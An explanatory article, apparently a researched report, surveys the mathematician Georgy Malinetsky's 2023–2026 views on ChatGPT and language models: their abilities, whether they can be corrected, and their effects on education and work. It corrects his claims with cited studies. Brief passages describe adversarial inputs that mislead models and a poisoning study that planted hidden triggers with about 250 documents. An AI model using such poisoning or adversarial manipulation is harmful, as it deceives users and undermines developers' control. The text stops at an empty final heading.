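# Georgy Malinetsky on ChatGPT and large language models, 2023–2024

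## Who is Georgy Malinetsky, and what did he think of AI before ChatGPT?

Georgy Malinetsky is a Russian mathematician who heads the department for modelling nonlinear processes at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. *Malinetskii Georgii Gennad'evich*, his entry in Math-Net.Ru's online directory of Russian mathematics, lists his date of birth as 3 February 1956 and dates his doctorate, the higher of Russia's two research degrees, to 1990. He works on systems of many interacting parts. Since the 1990s he has also applied ideas from that field to history, economics, defence and forecasts of Russia's future, and, by 2021, to artificial intelligence.

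ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, gave him a new example. It answers questions and writes text using a large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program made of many simple linked units, and training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of each link. Malinetsky had published on neural networks before ChatGPT, and he had a theory that he thought they fitted.

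### Institute, teacher and posts

Malinetsky often invokes the Keldysh Institute's Soviet history. In his autumn 2023 talk *Цивилизационные вызовы и большие научно-технические проекты России* ("Civilisational Challenges and Russia's Big Scientific and Technical Projects"), he named its founding fathers as the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, the spacecraft designer Sergei Korolev and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project. The institute opened in 1953 to supply the modelling and computation needed for projects like the bomb and the space programme. He sees those two projects as the model for what Russia should now do in computing.

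He opened the same talk by naming a second affiliation, a seat on the scientific council of the Military-Industrial Commission, through which the Russian government directs the arms industry. He told the audience that these two positions largely determine how he sees the questions under discussion. That seems true of his 2023 texts, in which he treats chips and AI as matters of sovereignty and weaponry as readily as matters of science.

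Malinetsky calls Sergei Kurdyumov his teacher. Kurdyumov (1928–2004) worked at the institute from 1953, directed it from 1989 to 1999 and built a research school there to study nonlinear systems, in which effects do not grow in proportion to their causes. Much of his work concerned "blow-up" regimes, processes in which some quantity grows to infinity in a finite time, as temperature can in the equations for a medium that heats itself. In 1997 Kurdyumov, Malinetsky and the physicist Sergei Kapitsa proposed a "theoretical history", which would use mathematical models of the past to support strategic planning.

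World population was the showpiece. Malinetsky's *Развитие и освоение компьютерного пространства и стратегическая стабильность* (2023) ("The Development and Mastering of Computer Space and Strategic Stability"), a short book that grew out of a conference talk, compares two equations for the number of people $N$ at time $t$. Thomas Malthus assumed that growth is proportional to numbers. Kapitsa made it proportional to their square:

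$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha N \quad \text{(Malthus)}, \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = \beta N^2 \quad \text{(Kapitsa)}$$

Malthus's equation gives a fixed doubling time. Kapitsa's has the solution $N = 1/\beta(t_f - t)$, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the population becomes infinite at $t_f$, which Malinetsky puts at about 2025. He acknowledges that this does not happen, because growth has slowed sharply, and he calls the slowdown the key event of the present age. He attributes the earlier speed to people passing useful know-how between regions and generations, so that a larger population also learns faster. The curve's fit does not establish this explanation, because several different causes could produce the same hyperbola.

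Two book series present the approach to a wider public. By his count in the autumn 2023 talk, more than 100 titles had appeared in "Synergetics: From the Past to the Future" since 2002, and more than 30 in "Future Russia", which looks 30 to 40 years ahead, since 2004. His *Synergetics: A New Style of Thinking* (2022) belongs to both series. He writes in the 2023 book, however, that most complex open systems have a horizon beyond which a forecaster must fall back on statistics, and he considers hopes of predicting the state of society a century ahead unfounded.

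### Self-organisation, order parameters and third nature

Synergetics is the study of self-organisation across the sciences, that is, of how order appears in a system of many interacting parts without direction from outside. Applause in a concert hall sometimes organises itself this way. People begin clapping at random, each adjusts a little to their neighbours, and after some seconds the whole hall is clapping in time. The physicist Hermann Haken coined the word "synergetics" from the Greek for joint action, and Malinetsky dates the field to the 1970s.

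Malinetsky contrasts this with organisation from above, such as the design of an aircraft, which requires about 1,500 parameters. The chief designer fixes five to seven of them, the deputies each fix another five to seven to meet the chief's figures, and so on down the ranks. Malinetsky thinks humans came to dominate the planet because they can also act together in large numbers without detailed orders. Hierarchy does not explain it, in his view, since bees, ants and primates also have elaborate hierarchies and their societies do not develop. He sees speech, writing, law, markets, printing and social networks as tools that make such collective action easier.

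An order parameter is one of the few leading variables that come to determine how a whole complex system behaves. The standard example is the laser. In an ordinary lamp, each atom emits light out of step with the rest. In a laser, once the energy supply passes a threshold, one light wave grows stronger than the others and brings the atoms into step with it. The strength of that wave is the order parameter, and it captures most of what matters about the billions of atoms. The aircraft office also runs on a few leading variables, but a person chose them.

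Malinetsky also uses the term bifurcation in nearly everything he writes about AI. It means a qualitative change in a system's behaviour when some parameter changes only slightly. His 2023 book illustrates it with a school equation, $x^2 = \lambda$, which has no real solution for negative $\lambda$ and two for positive $\lambda$, $+\sqrt{\lambda}$ and $-\sqrt{\lambda}$. If the equation described a real process, small accidents near $\lambda = 0$ would decide which branch the process took. Malinetsky says that the world and Russia are both at such a point, where a small party or even a book can tip the outcome. He is using the mathematics as an analogy here, since he does not say which measurable quantity corresponds to $\lambda$ for a country.

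"Third nature" is his name for the world of computing and telecommunications. The biosphere is the first nature and technology, with its factories, houses and roads, the second. A forest belongs to the first, a printing works to the second, and a phone that has taken over from the library, the bank and the post office to the third. He compares this third layer to the nervous system of modern society, and his reason for giving it a name of its own is that it alters how people self-organise. Three rules of thumb about the value $P$ of a network with $N$ members carry the argument:

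| Rule | Kind of network | Value | Effect of doubling the membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff's law | Broadcasting to listeners | $P \sim N$ | Value doubles |
| Metcalfe's law | Any member can reach any other | $P \sim N^2$ | Value quadruples |
| Reed's law | Members can form groups at will | $P \sim e^N$ | Value is roughly squared |

He writes that the internet moved society from Sarnoff's law to Reed's. The direction of this change is plausible, but he overstates its size, since Reed's formula counts every group that members could form, and nearly all of those groups never exist.

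In the autumn 2023 talk, Malinetsky described the training of neural networks as self-organisation among artificial neurons: the links between them change with practice until the network performs well, and nobody sets their strengths. People still set the goal, through the rules of a game or a stock of right answers, so the order arises with some outside direction. Malinetsky also recalled that Kurdyumov used to tell his pupils to wait ten or twenty years for the theory of self-organisation to bring about a revolution, and he declared that it had now happened. Kurdyumov died in December 2004, so the timing seems to fit, but the prediction is known from a pupil's memory of a spoken remark, and it was about synergetics in general.

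Malinetsky claims a closer connection in the 2023 book, saying that engineers relied on the theory of self-organisation to create neural networks. He names no engineer there who did so. It is reasonable to say that training resembles self-organisation, but the claim that synergetics produced the breakthrough is a historical one and would need evidence about what the builders of these systems had read and used.

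### What he held in 2021

*On the applied mathematics, artificial intelligence and computer calculations development* (Malinetskii and Smolin, 2021), a 49-page preprint from the Keldysh Institute, is the fullest statement of Malinetsky's position before ChatGPT. According to its abstract, thinkers focused on nature until the twentieth century, then on machines during the industrial twentieth century, with the computer as the chief result, and are now turning to the human being as the post-industrial phase begins. The abstract says applied mathematics is changing accordingly. Much of it is becoming an industry, and the growth of cryptography is pulling it from "continuous" mathematics, which deals with smoothly varying quantities, towards "discrete" mathematics, which deals with separate whole ones.

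The two authors took neural networks seriously. They wrote of a "neural network revolution" in machine learning that had already put into wide use devices that solve "intelligent" problems at the human level and above. They also argued that machines of limited means can deal with very complex problems, and that this contradicts the established philosophical view that thought rests on a soul with limitless possibilities.

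Their account of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to handle many kinds of problem rather than one, follows from the same idea. They hold that building AGI requires limited systems that can learn to solve many of the available problems, not a device with magical capabilities. This definition is modest and usable because it treats generality as a matter of learning and degree, and doesn't require consciousness or perfect reasoning.

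Malinetsky and Smolin added the condition that an AGI should cooperate with people and take "civilizational norms" into account, which they thought depended on social relations as well as engineering. In Malinetsky's 2023 texts, the world consists of separate civilisations, each with its own values, and Russia is one of them. The norms a machine should respect would then presumably differ from one civilisation to another, although the abstract does not draw that conclusion. It does call for an "agency approach" to AGI, which apparently means treating such systems as agents acting among people.

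Their forecast for computing was much less optimistic. They argued that repeated increases in computer performance had not led to breakthrough results on complex problems. They classed neural networks and quantum computers as new kinds of "analog" computing, and held that these could at best help with the "tasks of the past", not with the "tasks of the future" that belong to the post-industrial phase. Yet in the same abstract they call AI the key direction for expanding human capabilities and say it can change reality. The two statements are compatible if the tasks of the future concern people and society, where faster calculation may not help much. But the abstract gives no test for telling the two kinds of task apart, so almost any success of a neural network could be classed afterwards as the solution of an old task.

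The authors then proposed that Russian applied mathematicians should turn to the central problems of post-industrial society in Russia and work on them across disciplines. This might return Russia to the countries with advanced technology in the most important industries. The authors also wanted more attention to alternative approaches to AI.

A second text from that year, *Новое пифагорейство, сложность, искусственный интеллект* ("New Pythagoreanism, Complexity, Artificial Intelligence"), is more philosophical. Akhromeyeva and Malinetsky (2021) start from Leibniz's description of mathematics as the science of possible worlds and ask which worlds thinkers of different periods believed possible. Tatyana Akhromeyeva is a researcher in Malinetsky's department and a frequent co-author. Leibniz appears again in the 2023 texts, as the man who foresaw calculating machines impartial enough to judge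 people.

Malinetsky's interest in digital life goes back a little further. An article by Akhromeyeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov, who is at the Financial University in Moscow, lists a grant for an "interdisciplinary and methodological analysis" of technologies for designing the future and digital reality. The grant's number, 18-011-00567, suggests it dates from 2018. So he was treating the digital world as something a society designs, and might design badly, some years before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

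### The texts of 2023 and 2024

Malinetsky names ChatGPT in only two of his known texts from these years. The more important is a conference paper, *Искусственный интеллект в контексте системного анализа. Соблазны XXI века* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Context of System Analysis: Temptations of the 21st Century"). He last consulted its web sources on 10 September 2023, and the paper's identifier suggests it was published in 2024. He treats ChatGPT as one large language model among others, and in the summary he calls the rapid development of neural networks a triumph of synergetics.

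The other is the 108-page book on computer space, which St Petersburg's Polytechnic University published with the date 2023. A website devoted to Kurdyumov's memory posted it in March 2024, so it is easily mistaken for a 2024 work. It cites a subscriber figure for May 2023, so he cannot have finished it before then. In a discussion of the computer market, he describes ChatGPT as a program that writes code better than novice developers.

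The autumn 2023 talk has a passage on whether machines can think but does not mention ChatGPT. It quotes Vladimir Putin's speech of 5 October 2023, and the written version of the talk appeared online that November. Its main example of modern AI is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading player of the board game go in May 2017.

*Куда движется математика?* ("Where Is Mathematics Heading?"; Voitsekhovich and Malinetsky, 2023) describes science and mathematics as in a crisis that will end only when civilisation enters a more spiritual stage. It also concludes that reasoning with fixed concepts cannot capture things that develop. V. E. Voitsekhovich is the first author, so the article is weaker evidence of Malinetsky's own views.

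These statements overlap. The conference paper, the book and the talk all include a forecast by the AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee that half of American workers will lose their present occupation within 10 to 15 years. The Kurdyumov anecdote and the account of the AlphaGo match are almost word for word the same in the paper and the talk. A claim that appears in all three places is one Malinetsky stood by through 2023, but the repetition is little evidence of whether he had thought it through again.

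There is no known dated interview or recorded lecture in which Malinetsky names ChatGPT. This account of his views in 2023 and 2024 therefore relies on a written-up talk, a book expanded from another talk, and articles. An article by Malinetsky and Akhromeyeva (2025) in *Observatory of Culture* falls after this period and is relevant only to how his thinking developed later.

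## What did he say the new systems can and cannot do?

In his autumn 2023 talk, Malinetsky briefly discussed whether machines can think. He began with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to work out from written answers who is replying from another room. He said many programs had already passed this test. He thought the neural networks of the past decade had overcome many other barriers, and the milestone he cited was a board game.

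### The imitation game and go

Malinetsky got Turing's game partly wrong. In the talk he dates it to a 1952 book, though his own 2023 book correctly describes a 1950 article. More seriously, he gives the machine the wrong part in both texts. The game has a man (A), a woman (B) and a questioner (C), who must tell from their answers which is the man and which is the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took A's place and tried to mislead the questioner. In Malinetsky's version the machine plays C, and it passes if it makes fewer mistakes than a human questioner. This tests how well the machine sorts people into two classes, and a program with a fixed list of questions might do well at it without being able to hold a conversation.

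Malinetsky's claim that "many programs" had passed the Turing test was premature by Turing's own version of it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, passed as human in at most 41% of games, while real people did so in 63%. In their follow-up, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. A language model thus passed the test about a year and a half after Malinetsky made his claim.

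Malinetsky explained the recent advance through connectionism, the view that mental abilities lie in the links between nerve cells. He said the brain has about 86 billion neurons, and that biologists were surprised to find them not very different from other cells. Memory, logic and imagination, he reasoned, must therefore depend on links that form through learning and activity. He applied the same idea to artificial networks, so he saw their training as self-organisation. But people do more to direct training than set its goal, since the usual algorithm calculates how much each link contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

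His example was AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that won all three of its games against the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so no computer can search them all. He said engineers split a supercomputer into two neural networks, gave them the rules and let them train each other by playing. In the 2023 book and in papers of 2025 and 2026, he adds that the machine was given no games played by people.

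That describes a later program, AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero learned only from the rules and its own games, and that it beat AlphaGo Master, the version that had faced Ke Jie, by 89 games to 11. Master had started its training on human games. The early versions did contain two networks, one that proposed moves and one that estimated who was winning, but they did not play against each other.

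The mix-up does little harm to his claim that machines can learn without human examples, because AlphaGo Zero did so in go. The bigger problem is that AlphaGo was a poor guide to what ChatGPT could do. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play as many practice games as it needs and score them itself. A language model starts from text that people wrote, and many of the questions people ask it have no exact rules for judging the answer.

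### Exams and intelligence tests

Language models are more prominent in his next account, *Искусственный интеллект и революция в культуре* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution in Culture"; Malinetsky, Akhromeyeva and Toropygina, 2025), submitted in January 2025. It lists "large language systems" among the new technologies, next to board-game programs and tools for images and sound, but its main example is still vision. The human eye has about 120 million rods and 7 million cones, and the brain processes their signals in no more than 20 stages. A network, they write, can take in signals from billions of sensors and process them in more than a hundred stages. They call this superhuman, and compare the difficulty of getting such a system to explain what it "sees" to that of describing the world's beauty to a blind person. As a weakness of the time, they note that the winner of a 2024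 beauty contest for AI-generated women had a different number of fingers in different pictures.

Malinetsky wrote *Социальный и гуманитарный контексты искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("Social and Humanitarian Contexts of Artificial Intelligence") with Vladimir Ivanov, an economist on the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences. They give language models the "breakthrough role" in AI. They write that the models can translate between more than a hundred languages, argue for or against any thesis, write letters with jokes on request, compose music in a mixture of styles, and draw pictures and change them to order. But they think people often exaggerate what AI can do, and they want it to be an assistant with a narrow job.

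Both papers state that AI does better than people in almost all exams, including medical ones. This was roughly right for written exams, although the result depends on which people AI is compared with. OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth on a simulated American bar exam, but Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, put it below the 69th percentile. The medical claim now has better support. Microsoft AI (October 2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reported that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for physicians with reference books.

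The IQ figures are weaker. In the 2025 article, Malinetsky and colleagues write that AI usually scores above the level of a Nobel laureate and add the range "150–180", but it is unclear whether this range refers to the machines or the laureates. A paper from a year later gives separate ranges of 140–150 for laureates and 150–160 for "a number of" AI systems. Neither paper names a test, a model or a source for the machines' scores.

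IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the numbers translate into rarity:

| IQ | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 160 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 180 | about 1 in 20 million |

The publishers of the Wechsler test for adults calibrated its fourth edition on 2,200 people and capped the scale at 160, so a score of 180 would be an extrapolation. The journalist Maxim Lott gives chatbots an online test from Mensa Norway. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on it, well below 150, and 116 when he used questions that had never been online.

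High scores also did not carry over to other puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) tested o3 on visual puzzles that people can solve, and it scored 3%. That gap has since closed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs it. The IQ claim was thus too high when he first made it, and IQ was a bad measure of what the models could do. The 2026 paper partly concedes the second point, as it describes IQ as solving fairly simple problems quickly and remarks that life is not an IQ contest.

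### Programming and mathematics

The 2026 paper errs the other way on programming. Ivanov and Malinetsky write that AI can program "so far not too well", which is less generous than Malinetsky's 2023 remark that ChatGPT wrote better code than novice developers. Their 2026 judgement was out of date before the year ended. Jarred Sumner (July 2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described moving a project of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. AI-written code still falls short of what careful maintainers want. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison, on FrontierCode 2.0, the coding company Cognition's test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a change.

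Their account of mathematics was also out of date. They cite a teacher, known to one of them, who reported with alarm that AI could now solve olympiad problems for schoolchildren. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By December 2026, AI had moved well beyond school problems. GeekRadar reported that month, in *OpenAI's Four-Dimensional Poincaré Claim Hinges on One Sphere*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. In *Quantifying the Mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics that had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

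### Can anyone correct a neural network?

Ivanov and Malinetsky's main argument about limits is that neural networks cannot be corrected the way ordinary software can. These results do not refute it, because it does not depend on AI being weak. They put Windows XP at 45 million lines of code with half an error per thousand lines, or about 22,500 errors, and the industry average at 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines. With enough effort, they say, programmers could find and fix every one. Engineers instead train a neural network on examples, without knowing in advance what weights (the strengths of its links) will result, and they cannot correct it if they dislike something it does. Ivanov and Malinetsky conclude that people will have to treat such a system as another biological species, and they doubt that it could ever meet the official requirements for "trusted AI".

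A year earlier, Malinetsky had presented the same fact as an advantage. According to the 2025 article, programmers make one error per thousand lines of code, and money and effort can barely reduce that rate. The article recommends neural networks because nobody has to program them and they only need to be "taught to learn".

The 2026 paper supports the argument with a piece of school-level mathematics. A neural network, the authors write, recognises patterns by deciding which sample in a catalogue the new data are closest to. They compare this to Newton's method, a way of solving equations by improving a guess, and take the equation $z^3 - 1 = 0$. It has three roots among the complex numbers, which fill a plane instead of a line:

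$$z_1 = 1, \qquad z_2 = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i, \qquad z_3 = -\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i$$

From a guess $z_n$, the method calculates the next one:

$$z_{n+1} = z_n - \frac{z_n^3 - 1}{3z_n^2} = \frac{2z_n^3 + 1}{3z_n^2}$$

Almost every starting point ends at one of the roots. In the analogy, the starting point is the picture or question and the root is the network's answer. Two starting points only about 0.05 apart can end up at different roots:

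| Step | First start | Second start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.744 | −0.769 − 0.043i |
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.046 − 0.091i |
| 2 | 29.6 | −19.1 + 25.5i |
| End | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |

The first step brings both points close to zero. There the formula divides by a very small number, so the second step sends them about 30 units out in different directions. After that, each step shortens a point's distance from zero by about a third, until the point nears the root that lies roughly in its direction. The borders between the three regions are fractal, meaning they stay intricate at every magnification. Any circle around a border point, however small, contains starting points that lead to each of the three roots.

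The example proves that a simple rule with no randomness can give very different answers for nearly identical inputs, but not that pattern recognition must behave this way. If a program always picked the nearest root, three straight lines would divide the plane and there would be no fractal. Newton's method sends the second starting point to $z_2$, even though $z_3$ is the nearest root, and sends the first to the farthest root. Unlike Newton's method, a typical trained classifier passes the data through a fixed number of layers instead of repeating one step until the result settles.

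Real networks nevertheless have the weakness that worries the two authors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network classified it as a gibbon. They blamed the network's almost linear behaviour, which lets thousands of tiny changes, one for each pixel, add up to a large one, so their explanation doesn't require a fractal. Language models can go wrong in a similar way. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer to a maths problem by adding an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep. But they used an automated search to find such remarks, and Newton's method doesn't show how often an ordinary question lands near a border.

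Hallucination, where a model gives a fluent but false answer, needs another explanation, since it happens when nobody has tampered with the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) found two causes. The first is that some facts are rare in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has had only its basic training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The second is how models are marked. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing than by giving that answer. Developers can change the marking, so at least part of the problem can be corrected.

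"Cannot correct" is therefore too strong. Developers can read every weight in their network, though they can seldom tell what a particular weight does. They can train the network further on better examples, or try model editing, which alters selected weights to replace a single fact. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) reports that editing worked in 38.5% of cases under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier tests, and broke down after many edits in a row. Ivanov and Malinetsky are right that nobody can yet repair one fault in a large network and be confident that the repair will hold and has damaged nothing else.

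Ordinary software is also harder to repair than their contrast implies. In Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found in other people's programs, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026). The comparison with another species partly holds, because people learn what a dog will do by training and watching it, without a blueprint. But developers can copy a model, run the same test on the copies a million times, and return to an earlier version after a training mistake, which no one can do with a dog.

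### Sheremet's lower opinion

Igor Sheremet, a full member of the Academy who works at its Geophysical Centre, thinks much less of the technology. In *Большие языковые модели и их влияние на интеллектуальный потенциал человечества* ("Large Language Models and Their Impact on the Intellectual Potential of Humanity"), Sheremet (2026) calls language models "neuro-imitators" of conversation. He says a chatbot keeps a growing database of texts and builds its answer by taking each next word from one of them. This is inaccurate, because a trained model stores numerical weights rather than a database of texts. It can repeat some passages word for word, but it mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before.

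He accepts that chatbots have uses. They draft plausible documents on unfamiliar subjects, and they will chat to a language learner for hours, which few Spaniards or Vietnamese would do. The same method can also predict the next event in a series, such as the symptoms of an illness or the stages of a cyberattack. But he regards three defects as fundamental:

- The models hallucinate because they have no means of recognising meaning.
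- Anyone can poison their data with falsehoods.
- Their own output gradually clogs the data and makes their answers uniform and useless.

There is good evidence that poisoning is a danger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues used about 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Clogging is real but avoidable. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed that models deteriorate if each generation learns from the last one's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevented this by keeping the original human text in the training data.

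The claim about meaning has held up worst. Sheremet writes of the models' "obvious primitiveness", but models have settled questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which a system that only strung together other people's words should not be able to do. Malinetsky never made that mistake. He overrated the models' IQ and underrated their code, but his worry about faults that nobody can reliably remove applies to strong systems as much as weak ones, and becomes more serious as people give them more to do.

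## What dangers did he see for education, science and work?

Malinetsky gives his fullest account of what AI might do to people in a 2025 article on AI and culture, written with Akhromeyeva and Toropygina. They predict the "infantilisation" of most of the world's population, meaning that adults will come to think like children, who expect someone else to know things, make decisions and protect them. They think computers, phones and social networks had already begun this, and that AI will speed it up.

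### From too much information to infantilisation

The argument starts from the limits of the mind. People can weigh only five to seven factors when making a decision, and can work creatively with only five to seven others. Learning a profession, whether a historian's or a nuclear plant operator's, means mastering about 10,000 pages, and very few people manage a second 10,000.

The authors say that over thousands of years people learned to use information for profit, for pleasure or to adjust their behaviour to the group. Computers now deliver many times more information than anyone can handle, most of it useless, so people come to value all of it less. They call the result a kind of "social autism" and observe that nine out of ten seated passengers on the Moscow metro are looking at their phones. In Malinetsky's theory, self-organisation depends on people noticing and responding to one another,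 and if they stop, order has to come from above.

The last step uses the American psychologist Eric Berne's division of the personality into Child, Parent and Adult. The Child believes that somebody knows what to do and must be obeyed. The Parent follows tradition, while the Adult sees that circumstances have changed and takes responsibility for acting. The authors think life on screens strengthens the Child, which makes people easy to manipulate and monitor. AI would add personal comforts, such as music composed to suit a listener's mood at that moment, and fakes convincing enough to pass for a phone call from the boss.

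The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on. Few people would dispute that attention is limited, but the main evidence for infantilisation is a list of the 100 highest-grossing films, which includes *Star Wars*, *Harry Potter* and *Avatar* and few "adult" pictures. Such a list partly reflects families buying several tickets at once. The authors also report that 970 million people worldwide have mental disorders, but give no earlier figure to show a rise. Berne thought that everyone moves between all three states, and he credited the Child with creativity. The authors give no data on whether people who use AI hand over more of their decisions.

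### Chess, go and the artists

Their first example of AI's effect on culture comes from their own institute. The former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik once came there to propose a chess program, and one of the three authors objected that chess should be left to people. They write that "chess ended" when a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Spectators at grandmasters' matches now look at their phones to see whether the player will find the machine's best move. They say the human culture of go ended in the same way in 2017.

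They acknowledge, though, that people still watch chess. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths examined 5.8 million moves by professional go players from 1950 to 2021. They found that after AlphaGo, professionals chose better moves and more often tried ones that nobody had played before. The concern about the loss of meaning does have some basis, since Lee Sedol, one of the greatest go players, retired in 2019 and said that AI had become an opponent nobody could defeat.

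In the third example, artists known to one of the authors complained that they had lost about two thirds of their European orders to neural networks, which do worse work but are faster and cheaper and accept every correction. The article doesn't say how many artists complained or when the orders stopped. The date matters because sanctions and blocked payments also cut Russian freelancers off from European clients from 2022 onward. By 2026, Ivanov and Malinetsky were citing the same loss as "known cases", without further details.

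### What he blames on school reform

Much of the criticism of education in the 2025 article is unrelated to AI. Malinetsky and colleagues write that only 5–10% of Russian secondary schools teach acceptably. They trace the decline to reforms that began more than 30 years ago, when a "person-centred" approach associated with the psychologist Alexander Asmolov replaced the Soviet "subject-centred" one. Soviet schools marked pupils on what they had learned, whereas the new ones aim to develop the personality. The authors object that nobody knows how to measure this.

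| Complaint | Cause the authors give |
|---|---|
| Few good schools; over half of pupils use private tutors | School reforms |
| Almost no maths, physics or chemistry teachers to be found in Moscow | Private tutoring is easier and pays better |
| Students who have not read the classics or science fiction | Computers and screens |
| Decline of chess and go; artists' lost orders; convincing fakes | AI |

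They use the 2018 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, to show how far schools have fallen. Russia came 30th in mathematics with 488 points, while the four Chinese regions that took part scored 591. They conclude that the NATO countries have defeated the Soviet school system in every post-Soviet state. Their own list contradicts this, because Estonia came eighth with 523 points and Russia was one point below the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. PISA also began in 2000, so it cannot show how Soviet pupils would have done.

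As a remedy, the authors apply Malinetsky's idea of order parameters to the curriculum. They want schools to teach the few things that matter most and leave the details until someone needs them. They suggest a new subject, "human studies", and think Plutarch's lives of famous men teach more about people than an endless series of battles and dates. They want teachers to be able to remove pupils who disrupt a lesson or insult them. They would also scrap the Unified State Exam, which is both the school-leaving exam and the main route into university, and let university teachers choose their own students. They oppose mass higher education in subjects for which Russia has no jobs.

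Teaching fewer things more thoroughly makes sense when a phone can supply the details, but the article doesn't specify which ideas in mathematics or history to keep. One author was dismayed that, of about 250 first-year physics students at Moscow State University, none had heard of the poet and mathematician Omar Khayyam, and a slimmer curriculum might well leave him out. As for the proposal on university admissions, the state introduced the exam partly to reduce bribery and to give applicants from the provinces a better chance, and the article offers no other way to do either.

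### The paradox of removing the teacher

In the 2026 paper, Ivanov and Malinetsky present AI as a direct threat to schools and describe a "paradox of removing the teacher". A teachers' union estimates a shortage of 250,000 teachers. With 681,693 in post, about 27% of positions would be empty. The mathematician Alexei Savvateev, whom they quote, puts the share at a third to a half. Ivanov and Malinetsky accuse the leaders of Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE), who influenced education policy for decades, of believing that computers would replace people. They think two years of remote lessons during the pandemic proved this wrong.

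The authors fear that AI will hide the shortage, which it did not cause, by helping students imitate an education they haven't had. They say Russians spent 158 million roubles on tiny hidden earphones during the 2025 exam season. They also report that future programmers at HSE have split into those who rely on AI and those who try to learn the job themselves. Now that AI can solve olympiad problems, teachers can no longer tell from even the hardest homework what a pupil understands. Copying is much easier than understanding, they write, and AI could very quickly paralyse the whole education system.

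Good evidence supports the part about copying. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave maths practice to nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam they sat without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers removed most of the harm.

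Three randomised trials reported in 2026 point in different directions:

- Google DeepMind (June 2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, found that eight weeks with its Gemini tutor, in lessons that teachers led, raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger pupils gained most.
- Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Practice on the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor produced small gains, much like those without one, and pupils seldom used the tutor.
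- Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to about the 36th percentile.

These results don't support a forecast of general collapse, but they fit the authors' view that teachers should do the teaching. In the clear success, a teacher was in charge, so it isn't evidence that AI can fill a vacant teaching post.

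Russian officials now say much the same. The deputy science minister Konstantin Mogilevsky said in November 2026 that AI cannot replace teachers and that their role is growing, according to the teachers' newspaper *Uchitelskaya Gazeta*. A month earlier, RIA Novosti reported the education ministry's view that AI should give teachers clear tools and support. Even HSE's former rector, Yaroslav Kuzminov, discussed the need to treat AI's answers critically in a 2025 conversation with the education researcher Elena Kazakova. If AI does replace teachers in Russia, it will more likely be because schools cannot fill the posts.

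### A thesis by ChatGPT and a calculator in the exam

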